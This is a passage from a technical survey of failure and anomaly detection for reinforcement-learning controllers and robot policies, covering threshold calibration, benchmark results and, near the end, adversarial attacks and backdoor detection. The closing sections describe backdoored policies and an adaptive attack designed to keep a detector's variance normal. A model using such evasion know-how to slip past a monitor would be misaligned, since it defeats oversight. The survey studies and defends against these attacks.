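Two details could raise the false-alarm rate above 1%. First, DEXTER+C subtracts the mean normal score but no slack, so the sum tends to reach higher values in longer episodes, and the threshold suits only episodes about as long as the recorded ones. Second, the published pseudocode resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative during deployment, but not during calibration. These resets can only raise the sum, so a threshold calibrated without them would be too low. For independent scores, the false-alarm rate would be about 2% instead of 1%.

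CUSUM also accumulates normal differences between the phases of a task. In the lander benchmark, its average AUROC was 0.495, the lowest of eight detectors. It was not the best detector even on gradual drift, which should suit it. Its score tended to be higher later in normal flights, which may partly explain these results.

### Conformal calibration on whole episodes

Conformal calibration also uses one number per episode, and it gives a provable bound on the false-alarm rate. The designer records N normal episodes, keeps the highest score from each, and uses those scores to set a constant threshold. A new normal episode causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. This replaces the 500 correlated tests in an episode with a single test, so the proof requires only the episodes to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned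 Robot Policies* uses the same argument for STAC, whose running sum is always highest at the end of an episode.

If the N recorded episodes and the new one are exchangeable, the new maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1. Let m₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest recorded maximum. Without ties,

P(m_new ≤ m₍ₖ₎) = k / (N + 1).

To keep the false-alarm rate per episode at or below α, the designer sets the threshold to m₍ₖ₎, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

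For a level of 10% and nine episodes, k is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine maxima. With eight episodes, k would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight maxima. Using the highest as the threshold would still give a false-alarm rate of one in nine, or 11%, which is above the 10% level. The minimum number of episodes is 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a level of 5% and 99 for 1%.

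*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates each task on 19 successful runs, the minimum for a level of 5%, so the threshold is the highest score in any of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 0.9 quantile of the maximum score per run. With few runs, the exact definition of the quantile matters. If the threshold is the ninth-lowest of ten such maximums, the false-alarm rate is 2/11, or 18%, instead of 10%.

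The same proof covers some thresholds that vary over time. Xu and colleagues and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* use a method that splits the normal episodes into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ(t) at each step. For each episode i in the second group, the method computes the largest deviation,

Rᵢ = maxₜ |zᵢ(t) − μ(t)| / s(t),

where s(t) sets how wide the band should be at each step. Ranking these values gives a constant c, and the threshold is μ(t) + c·s(t). Each episode again contributes one number. The cost is that only the second group counts towards the minimum. If a designer has ten runs and splits them evenly, the lowest possible level is 1/6, or 17%.

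If two detectors are each calibrated to a false-alarm rate of at most α, and an alarm requires both to exceed their thresholds, as in FIPER, the combined rate is also at most α. If either detector can raise the alarm alone, the combined rate can be as high as 2α, so each must be calibrated at α/2 to keep it within α. Similarly, monitoring 20 readings separately at a total level of 5% would require a level of 0.25% for each, and therefore at least 399 normal episodes. Calibrating only the largest standardised score across the readings requires at least 19.

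### When the false-alarm guarantee fails

Exchangeability fails when normal conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment and the operator's behaviour as reasons its conformal guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. Suppose the maximum scores of normal episodes are Gaussian and the threshold is at their 90th percentile. If wear raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 39%. Such a shift probably explains many of the false alarms in Xu and colleagues' towel tests.

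A new task has the same effect. Park and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, and they note that the guarantee requires the two to be exchangeable. They describe this split as standard practice, since nobody has runs of an unseen task at calibration time.

Fitting the detector and its threshold on the same runs breaks exchangeability too. FIPER trains its novelty network on the successful runs that also set its threshold. The network therefore probably gives those runs lower scores than new normal runs, so the threshold may be too low.

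Even under unchanged conditions, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the designer might have recorded, and the threshold from one particular set can perform much worse. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that the coverage for a single set follows a Beta distribution when scores are independent and continuous.

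With nine episodes and a level of 10%, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20% if all nine maxima are among the lowest 80% of normal maxima, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or 13%. The probability that the rate exceeds 10% is 0.9⁹, or 39%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of a rate below 10% can still use the highest maximum as the threshold but needs 29 episodes, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

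None of this bounds the miss rate. Feldman and colleagues bound it using unsafe examples. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe, and the method stores the last state of each stopped run. It then flags any new state within a set distance of a stored one, with the distance chosen so that at most a share ε of future unsafe runs goes unflagged. By the same rank argument, a miss rate of 10% requires at least nine unsafe examples. The method does not bound the false-alarm rate. If the distance measure separates safe and unsafe states poorly, the detector meets its miss-rate target by flagging most of the safe states.

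### PAC-Bayes bounds

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object to conformal calibration because it gives only an average guarantee. On a toy problem with a 5% error target, their conformal predictors met the target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer trains a probability distribution D over predictors, starting from a distribution D₀ that doesn't depend on the N training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those environments,

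true error ≤ training error + √[ (KL(D‖D₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

The error counts false alarms and missed failures over whole runs. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution, so the bound is weaker when a predictor fits its data through large adjustments.

The bound requires a lot of data. With δ at 0.01 and a KL term of zero, the square root is 0.60 for nine environments, 0.19 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000. Farid and colleagues trained a failure predictor for a drone on 20,000 simulated environments, half for the starting distribution and half for the bound. They also trained predictors for a robot arm that grasps mugs, using 10,000 environments. The arm's three policies differ in how often they fail:

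| Task | Runs that fail (simulation) | Bound on prediction error | Error in simulation | Error on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 0.128 | 0.101 | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 0.154 | 0.125 | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12% | 0.087 | 0.058 | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22% | 0.130 | 0.101 | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 49% | 0.142 | 0.118 | 4 of 30 |

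The bounds are close to the errors measured in simulation. The last column has too few real trials to confirm or refute the bounds, and the proof doesn't cover differences between simulation and reality.

A bound on total error can also be low when the predictor misses failures. In the toy problem, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure once at least 87.5% of the runs succeed. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Conformal calibration on normal episodes can't provide both. Their method is supervised, because it needs to be told which training runs failed.

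For a single threshold on a fixed score, the Beta distribution already gives a high-probability guarantee, and 29 normal episodes are enough for the example above. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the designer wants to use the same data to train the whole predictor and bound its error.

### Thresholds that adapt after deployment

Both kinds of guarantee assume that conditions in deployment resemble those in calibration. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, drop this assumption and adjust the threshold as the robot works. Their monitor for VLAs, SFF, receives a success or failure label after each run. SFF is supervised, but its threshold rule would work with any score between 0 and 1.

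Only successful runs change the threshold τ, since an alarm can be false only in a run that succeeds. After each success,

τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the run triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With their settings, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine quiet successes, which is a rate of 10%.

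Adding up the updates gives the long-run guarantee. After n successes, the number of false alarms minus αn equals the total change in the threshold τ divided by η. The threshold can't move far outside 0 to 1, because a score can never exceed a threshold of 1 and nearly always exceeds one below 0. The total change is therefore at most 1 + η, and the false-alarm rate is within (1 + η)/(ηn), or 21/n, of the target, however conditions change. This margin is about 0.02 after 1,000 successes, but 0.21 after 100, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 31%.

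Jadhav and colleagues tested the rule on simulated manipulation tasks with a small VLA. After 200 normal runs, conditions changed without notice every 60 runs. The light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera moved, or parts of the robot wore out. Across the test suites, SFF flagged 8.2% to 8.9% of successful runs, close to the target of 10%. A fixed conformal band for SAFE, the monitor trained on failed runs, flagged 8.2% to 23.2%.

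Under compound drift, when light and objects changed together, SFF's false-alarm rate was 19% to 37%. With the same threshold rule but no further training of its score, the rate was 14% to 28%. Failures were frequent in these conditions, so few successful runs were available to update the threshold. In the worst case, 78% of runs failed, which leaves about 13 updates in a block of 60 runs. These rates don't violate the guarantee, because it covers the total over all conditions and not each one separately.

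Updating the threshold after every run, including failures, made the detector far less useful. On the suite the researchers used for design, the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.5%, but the detector flagged only 29% of failed runs, compared with 94% when the threshold was updated only after successes. Updating after every run adjusts the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of all runs. If a third of the runs fail, a detector that catches most failures flags more than 10%, so the threshold rises until the detector misses most of them.

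The 94% figure includes alarms at the very end of a run, which makes it less impressive. Every simulated failure lasts until the time limit, so a plain timer could flag all failures on the same tasks with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. Jadhav and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included only alarms raised before the shortest successful run of the task would have ended. On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, SFF flagged 48% of failures by that point, and the version without further training flagged 39%.

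Changing the threshold doesn't help if failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones. SFF therefore also refits the last layer of its network after each run, by least squares with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. In simulation, this raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of five test suites and made no clear difference on the fifth. On 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, the average AUROC after a change of task or policy version was 0.656 with refitting and 0.536 without. Learning from outcomes wasn't always an advantage. A label-free novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance to successful runs, did better than SFF on one suite (0.805 against 0.748) and worse on another (0.663 against 0.736).

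The false-alarm results come only from simulation. The real tests had five calibration runs each, too few for a false-alarm target of 10%, so Jadhav and colleagues set the target at 50% and did not report a false-alarm rate for these tests.

The rule also assumes that every run continues to its end after an alarm. If an operator stops the robot instead, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. If the monitor leaves those runs out, the only successes it counts are runs without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold, so false alarms would become increasingly frequent. Jadhav and colleagues recognise that stopping a run hides its outcome, but have studied the effect only on recorded runs.

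### When faults are rare

Even a detector that meets its target can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is abnormal, and the detector catches 95% of abnormal episodes and flags 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 episodes it raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are true.

Catching every abnormal episode would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, because it would only increase the number of true alarms from 95 to 100. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, since about half of the alarms would then be true. Setting a conformal threshold at that rate requires at least 999 normal episodes, far more than the 10 to 50 successful runs per task that FIPER used.

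Tests on robots rarely show the problem because they include many failures. If one run in five fails, 83% of the same detector's alarms are true, and if half of the runs fail, as in many test sets, 95% are. An operator whose robot seldom fails has to recalculate this share from the false-alarm rate and the expected frequency of faults. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes even more data than setting the threshold. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 normal episodes without a false alarm.

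## Error rates measured in controlled comparisons

Most published error rates come from papers that propose a new detector, and each paper uses its own set of faults, controllers and thresholds. In 2026 Mittag and colleagues published two studies that test many detectors on the same faults. The first, OOD-RL-Bench, appeared in July and compares eight detectors on one lander controller. The second appeared in November. It introduces ACTI, their forward-and-reverse dynamics detector, and compares fifteen detectors on sixty controllers. Because ACTI is their own method, they settled on the three main comparisons before seeing any detector's results.

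### Matched-time evaluation

Both studies start each fault a third of the way into an episode. An AUROC that compares the scores after that point with the scores before it favors any score that rises with time. A detector that output only the step number would have an AUROC of 1, because every step after the onset has a higher number than every step before it.

Matched-time evaluation avoids this by pairing each faulty flight with a normal flight that has the same random seed. Mittag and colleagues compare the two flights' scores over the same late steps. The step counter produces identical scores in both flights, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

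Matching reduced the Lyapunov detector's AUROC on the lander from 0.90 to 0.54, which is close to chance. This detector measures how quickly a stretch of flight diverges from the most similar stretch in the normal recordings. Even on flights with no fault, it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. PEDM, which scores the prediction errors of an ensemble of dynamics models, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Kernel density scores tended to fall during a normal flight, so a comparison without matching would have understated that detector's performance.

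In the second study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, could distinguish late steps from early ones in normal episodes. Mittag and colleagues found that giving ACTI's models the controller's action raised the AUROC by 0.01 when they used matching and ten policies per environment. An early trial on a single policy, without matching, had suggested a gain of 0.09.

Matching removes the bias but not the extra variation that drift causes. Suppose a normal score rises steadily from 0 to 1 after the onset, and a fault adds 0.1 at every step. The faulty flight scores higher at every step, but the AUROC is only 0.60 because the method pools all the steps before ranking them. A detector can still raise its AUROC by subtracting the normal average for each timestep, as ACTI does.

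Live faults complicate the comparison because they change the flight. A faulty lander may still be in the air after its fault-free twin has landed, and a detector gets credit for detecting that difference too. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these effects.

### Eight detectors on one lander

For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector on 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 faulty flights for each of nine faults. These are the averages over the nine faults:

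| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay (steps, at most 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

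The time-series detector summarises a sliding window of readings by statistics such as their mean, spread and slope.

PEDM ranks abnormal steps best, but a threshold that caught 95% of them would also trigger an alarm on 38% of normal steps. That figure is favourable because Mittag and colleagues compute it separately for each flight and then average, whereas a deployed detector has to use one threshold for every flight and fault.

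PEDM's long delay comes from its strict threshold, which is the highest score in held-out normal data. Many abnormal scores were higher than the normal twin's but still below this threshold.

The time-series detector looks like the better compromise, with nearly the same AUROC and a delay of 49 steps. But part of its speed may come from a looser threshold, which can't be ruled out because the published tables don't give the false-alarm rates at the detectors' thresholds. When the readings arrived late, it raised its first alarm after 73 steps on average, but with an AUROC of only 0.533. Its score barely distinguished the two flights, so most of those alarms were probably false and happened to come after the onset.

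### Easy and hard faults

The best detector differed from fault to fault:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
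| Readings up to ten steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Larger state changes at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Larger changes only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |
| Changes that grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |

No single detector achieves every AUROC in this column, and an engineer who doesn't know which fault will occur can't choose the best detector for it.

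The first four faults change recorded readings abruptly, often to values or sequences that never occur in normal flight. For example, shuffling a reading in time makes the lander's recorded altitude jump from step to step. Such jumps are easy to detect, so detecting them is little evidence that a method would detect a sensor that fails more gradually.

Detection accuracy also depends on how severe the fault is. The AUROC of 0.927 for larger state changes was measured on a fault that made every change 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were only 15% too large, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, and catching 95% of abnormal steps would have meant false alarms on about 70% of normal ones.

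Kernel density ranked first on the stuck engine because the craft soon drifted into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues point out that the density model detects those states, and that this result doesn't show that it can identify an actuator fault.

The main-engine fault may be easier to detect than its AUROC suggests, because the labels also count the unaltered steps after the onset as abnormal. If the main engine fires on a share q of steps, a detector that is perfect on those steps and at chance on the rest has an AUROC of (1 + q)/2. A q of about 27% would give PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 and an FPR at 95% TPR of 0.93, close to the measured 0.876. The paper doesn't report q, so this is only a possible explanation. Even if it is correct, it doesn't account for the delay of 334 steps, which means that PEDM in effect never raised an alarm.

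Late readings are hard to detect for a different reason, since each one comes from a normal flight. PEDM can compare them with the controller's current actions, which probably explains its lead, but its AUROC of 0.697 is still too low for a useful alarm.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The November study extends the comparison to the lander, Acrobot, three simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For Breakout, all the detectors receive the last four screens, reduced to 128 numbers by a fixed random projection. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and treated each policy as one independent observation, because episodes from the same policy are similar.

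They also chose the severity of each fault without looking at any detector. They measured how much a fault altered the recorded flight, using one pilot policy per environment. They then set five levels at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could produce. They screened 54 combinations of fault and environment and rejected 15, for example because a higher setting had a smaller effect or made the simulator unstable. Only four faults passed in every environment: noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The original plan required six, but they lowered the minimum after the screening and before running any detector.

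These are the results for 12 of the 15 detectors, averaged over the four faults, five levels and six environments. Scoring time is the median across environments:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay (steps) | Scoring time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11 | 1.7 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.150 | 18 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 13 | 222 |
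| Residual of one dynamics model | 0.911 | 0.240 | 12 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.221 | 39 | 14 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27 | 2.9 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.329 | 31 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 0.505 | 183 | 2.6 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.608 | 47 | 38 |
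| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.829 | 225 | 15 |

Every detector's threshold was set at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and each raised an alarm on about 5% of new normal steps. This makes the delays easier to compare than in the first study, but chance still contributes to them. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise its first after 19 steps on average, and PEDM's delay of 13 steps is not much shorter. ACTI's score is smoothed, so its false alarms cluster and chance alone would take longer to trigger one. Its 11-step delay is therefore stronger evidence that it detects anomalies than a similar delay would be for a detector using unsmoothed residuals.

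DEXTER+C, which adds a CUSUM rule to DEXTER, took 132 steps to detect anomalies, compared with 46 for DEXTER. The two figures aren't directly comparable because DEXTER+C's threshold came from the highest sum in each normal episode, a stricter rule than DEXTER's.

The average also hides differences between environments. ACTI and PEDM scored 0.988 and 0.981 on Humanoid, but 0.909 and 0.805 on Breakout. The time-series detector scored 0.974 on Humanoid but only 0.698 on Acrobot.

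The computing times in the last column rule out fewer detectors than they might seem to. A controller that acts 50 times per second has 20,000 microseconds per step, so PEDM fits easily. DEXTER took between 4,000 and 117,000 microseconds depending on the environment, so it may be too slow. The simple time-series detector was nearly as accurate as DEXTER with about a thousandth of the computation. This agrees with what Aljaafari and colleagues found when they reduced DEXTER's features to two, though neither 2026 study includes their detector.

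### Where ACTI's lead comes from

ACTI's lead doesn't come from its reverse model. The forward-only version's AUROC was 0.002 higher than the full version's, well within the statistical uncertainty, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.004 higher, a statistically significant difference.

Averaging the score over 20 steps produced most of the measurable gain. At the middle severity, it raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Centring the score separately at each timestep raised the AUROC by another 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps.

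ACTI's average lead over PEDM is 0.041, about as much as smoothing alone adds at the middle severity. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, PEDM scores single steps and has neither smoothing nor centring. A smoothed PEDM might therefore close much of the gap, but they didn't test one. ACTI led PEDM by 0.923 to 0.827 at the weakest severity and by only 0.01 to 0.02 at the strongest levels. That pattern would fit smoothing being behind much of the lead, since averaging helps most when the signal is weak.

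PEDM's complexity also improved detection only slightly. Using a single network's prediction error as the score came within 0.006 of PEDM and took less than a three-hundredth of the scoring time. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) also found that a simple score did best. On 700 normal and 5,250 altered segments from a simulated pushing task, the plain prediction error had an AUROC of 0.982. Scaling the error by its normal spread gave 0.972, and taking the maximum of several scores gave 0.957.

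Prashant and colleagues argue that a detector of altered transitions can't identify an unfamiliar state as the cause of a problem. Mittag and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adding a Mahalanobis distance for the current state and action to ACTI, but the AUROC didn't improve. This is only weak evidence against the extra score, because none of the four shared faults puts an undamaged system into an unfamiliar state where normal physics still applies.

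### Why the two studies' figures differ

PEDM's average delay was 272 steps in the first comparison and 13 in the second. Much of this difference must come from the threshold, which was the highest normal score in the first study and the 95th percentile in the second.

Haider and colleagues had already encountered this problem when they introduced PEDM. Its AUROC on HalfCheetah was 0.93, but its F1 was only 0.60 when the threshold was set to the highest validation score. Raising an alarm at every step would have given an F1 of about 0.67, because half of the steps were abnormal. Lowering the threshold to the mean validation score raised F1 to 0.83 on HalfCheetah but reduced it from 0.92 to 0.62 on CartPole.

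The choice of faults also affects the scores. The four faults that qualified everywhere in the November study were among the easier ones in July, when the highest detector score for each fault averaged 0.98 across those four and 0.83 across the other five. ACTI's 0.958 and PEDM's 0.874 therefore don't show that ACTI would lead by 0.084 on the original nine faults.

Fault severity has the opposite effect. It lowers the November figures, which include weak faults. On the lander, PEDM's AUROC for enlarged state changes was 0.927 in July, at one high severity, and 0.790 in November, averaged over five levels. For gradually growing changes, it was 0.869 in July and 0.729 in November.

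ACTI's results vary much more across the 15 combinations that qualified only in some environments, which Mittag and colleagues report separately. It scored about 0.99 on shuffled readings in Humanoid, 0.805 on enlarged state changes in the lander, about 0.68 on late readings in the lander and Breakout, and 0.630 on action-dependent changes in Acrobot. ACTI or one of its variants came first in ten of the 15 combinations, and PEDM came first in two.

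### The missing comparison with critics

Neither study tests the TD error or disagreement among critics, since the ensembles in both consist of dynamics models.

Haider and colleagues considered including UBOOD, the critic-based detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues, but left it out because it handles only discrete actions. They could still have tested the underlying idea, because they trained their controllers with TD3, a continuous-action algorithm with two critics. The disagreement between those critics could have served as a score without extra training.

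Other studies compare critic-based methods only with each other. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested three ways of estimating a controller's uncertainty, and *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds several such methods to one Q-learning algorithm. The 2022 paper notes that a finite ensemble need not give meaningful uncertainty for extreme inputs. No published experiment appears to compare critic disagreement or the TD error with a dynamics or density model on the same faults.

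The closest substitute for a test of a critic is the Progress Probes experiment on robot policies. Its value-like estimate of progress did worse than a density model on familiar tasks and better on new ones. That estimate comes from a regression on elapsed time, so the result may not carry over to a critic.

Disagreement among dynamics models also provides indirect evidence about critic disagreement, since both depend only on the current state and action. It did worse than prediction errors in both 2026 studies, and critic disagreement would probably share this weakness when the dynamics change. The TD error, by contrast, includes the observed outcome and the reward. None of the fifteen detectors in the November study uses the reward, so when Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward, the transition detectors' scores did not change. A CUSUM detector that received the reward reached an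 AUROC of up to 0.96.

A first test of the TD error would not require training another model. OOD-RL-Bench stores the states, actions and rewards of each flight, and Mittag and colleagues have released the lander's Q-network, so anyone could compute the TD errors from these.

### Dynamics models against density models

Direct comparisons between dynamics and density detectors do exist. Haider and colleagues compared PEDM with several density and distance detectors on their strong disturbances and obtained these AUROCs:

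| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Distance to nearest normal states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Distance to nearest normal transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Part of PEDM's lead arises because these tests did not compare normal and faulty steps from matching times in an episode. In CartPole and Pusher, the robot moves briefly to a stable position and then stays there. The opening movement makes up little of the normal data, so density detectors give it high anomaly scores, even though it nearly always comes before the fault. With disturbances of about 1%, which hardly affected the controller, the isolation forest's AUROC on CartPole was as low as 0.23. The November study avoids this problem, and PEDM still did better there than Mahalanobis distance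 or kernel density.

The same effect may explain why DEXTER, which also uses isolation forests, did worse on severe disturbances than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues compared it with PEDM on ten disturbances of each kind. DEXTER's average AUROC fell from 0.74 on the minor disturbances to 0.65 on the severe ones, while PEDM's rose from 0.65 to 0.93, as one would expect.

The time DEXTER needs to fill a window may not be the only reason. Nasvytis and colleagues also compared steps within the same episode, and none of their published AUROCs is below 0.5, as would happen if they had replaced lower values with one minus the AUROC. With that replacement, Haider's isolation forest would have scored 0.77 on minor disturbances and 0.58 on severe ones on CartPole, compared with DEXTER's averages of 0.75 and 0.62. DEXTER's scores may therefore partly reflect the contrast between the opening movement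 and later steps, which a real fault may weaken. The results for minor disturbances were also suspiciously uniform, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten and average delays between 42 and 54 steps.

This is a conjecture, and the match is looser on Reacher. Mittag and colleagues found no such drift in DEXTER's scores on normal episodes, but they used neither CartPole nor Reacher. With matched times, DEXTER's AUROC rose with severity, from 0.780 at the weakest level to 0.962 at the strongest. Running DEXTER on normal CartPole episodes with made-up fault labels would show whether the conjecture is correct.

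This doubt doesn't apply to DEXTER's advantage over PEDM on a stream of pure correlated noise, because that stream has no opening movement. The 2026 studies don't include correlated noise, so they don't test that result.

### Conditions the tests leave out

All these comparisons use simulators, and the researchers inject one fault at a time at a known step. Mittag and colleagues list real sensor noise, hardware wear and combinations of faults among the conditions they didn't cover. The normal test episodes come from the same simulator settings as the training data, so they also omit ordinary changes, such as a new payload or a repaired joint, that may alter a healthy robot's scores.

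The frequency of faults is also artificial. Matched-time evaluation uses equal numbers of normal and abnormal steps, while a deployed controller may run for weeks between faults. Neither 2026 paper reports the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm, which an operator would need to know. They also don't show how the delays would change at a stricter threshold. The change could be large, judging by PEDM's two delays of 13 and 272 steps.

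The labels also mark every fault as something to detect, even if the controller can cope with it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared several detectors with safety in mind and found it difficult to separate harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. Standard evaluations could be misleading, depending on which events the researchers had defined as unknown.

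## Deliberately altered inputs and the limits of detection

An attacker can study the controller, and sometimes the detector too, and pick the input that does the most harm. The faults in these comparisons were not chosen to defeat a detector. The false-alarm rate stays the same under attack because it depends only on normal operation. But the miss rate depends on the attack, so a rate measured on stuck engines or random noise doesn't apply to deliberately chosen inputs.

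### How an attack differs from a fault

A small change can have a large effect if someone chooses it well. Suppose a network takes four greyscale screens of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input for Atari controllers, and outputs the sum of their 28,224 pixel values. If each value randomly rises or falls by 0.003, the changes mostly cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.5. If all the values move in the same direction, the output moves by about 85. A detector that measured only the size of the input change would give both cases the same score. Small changes can also add up in real networks, although those networks aren't plain sums.

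The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists altered observations among the most studied attacks on learned controllers. During training, attackers can also give the policy a backdoor, a harmful response that stays inactive until a trigger appears. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with the detector in mind. A test without adaptive attacks only shows how well the detector works against attackers who ignore it.

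### Predicted screens and action probabilities

An early detector for controllers combined a dynamics model with the policy's action probabilities. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current Atari screen x̂ₜ from earlier screens and actions. The anomaly score compares the policy's action probabilities for the predicted and observed screens:

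z = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|.

If the policy moves up with probability 0.9 on the predicted screen and 0.2 on the observed one, and otherwise moves down, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Visual changes that don't affect the action probabilities leave the score at zero.

Lin and colleagues' detector needed no attack examples, and on five games it generally did better than an autoencoder and a dropout-based detector. They altered half of the screens and counted only alterations that changed the action. They report precision and recall curves but no false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold. Their attacker knew the policy but not the detector. The detector's predictor takes earlier screens as input, which may also be altered, and they assume that alterations aimed at the policy hardly affect the predictor. An adaptive attacker might violate that assumption.

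Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, instead measure how sharply the policy's confidence in its preferred action curves around an observation. They reason that an attacker's search tends to end where this curvature is unusual. They set the detection threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the curvature score in a normal run. They report results at a false-alarm rate of 1% of observations and find that the method still works against attacks designed to evade it. Their theory assumes that the attacker's search reaches a local minimum of a particular function, but they acknowledge that real attacks may not reach one.

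### Uncertainty about the final reward

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) detects backdoors with a score closer to critic uncertainty. It fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes without triggers to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. Each prediction has a variance, which usually grows with distance from the training data. The model needs a complete episode, so at each step the detector joins the history so far to the endings of stored normal episodes. The score is the average of the middle half of the resulting variances.

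The average AUROC was 0.856 on three Atari games in which the trigger was a small square of pixels. It was 0.859 on four two-player games in which the opponent's movements were the trigger. Guo and Huang also give error rates for Q-Inception, an attack from 2025:

| Game | AUROC | False alarms, share of normal steps | Misses, share of triggered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 10.1% | 24.7% |
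| Breakout | 0.864 | 9.7% | 20.4% |

At these rates, a normal episode of 200 steps, the maximum length they used, would contain about 20 false alarms.

STRIP, a defence adapted from image classification, did better on the ordinary pixel triggers, averaging 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. When the backdoor was a separate program that took over once the trigger appeared, STRIP's score fell to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

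In an adaptive test on two of the two-player games, the attacker chose harmful actions that kept the variance at its normal level. The policy learned this backdoor only when the attacker corrupted more than 40% of the training data. With that much corruption, the policy played worse even without the trigger, and the variance rose. This result is encouraging, but the test covers only one way an attacker could adapt.

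### Checking the camera against the joint sensors

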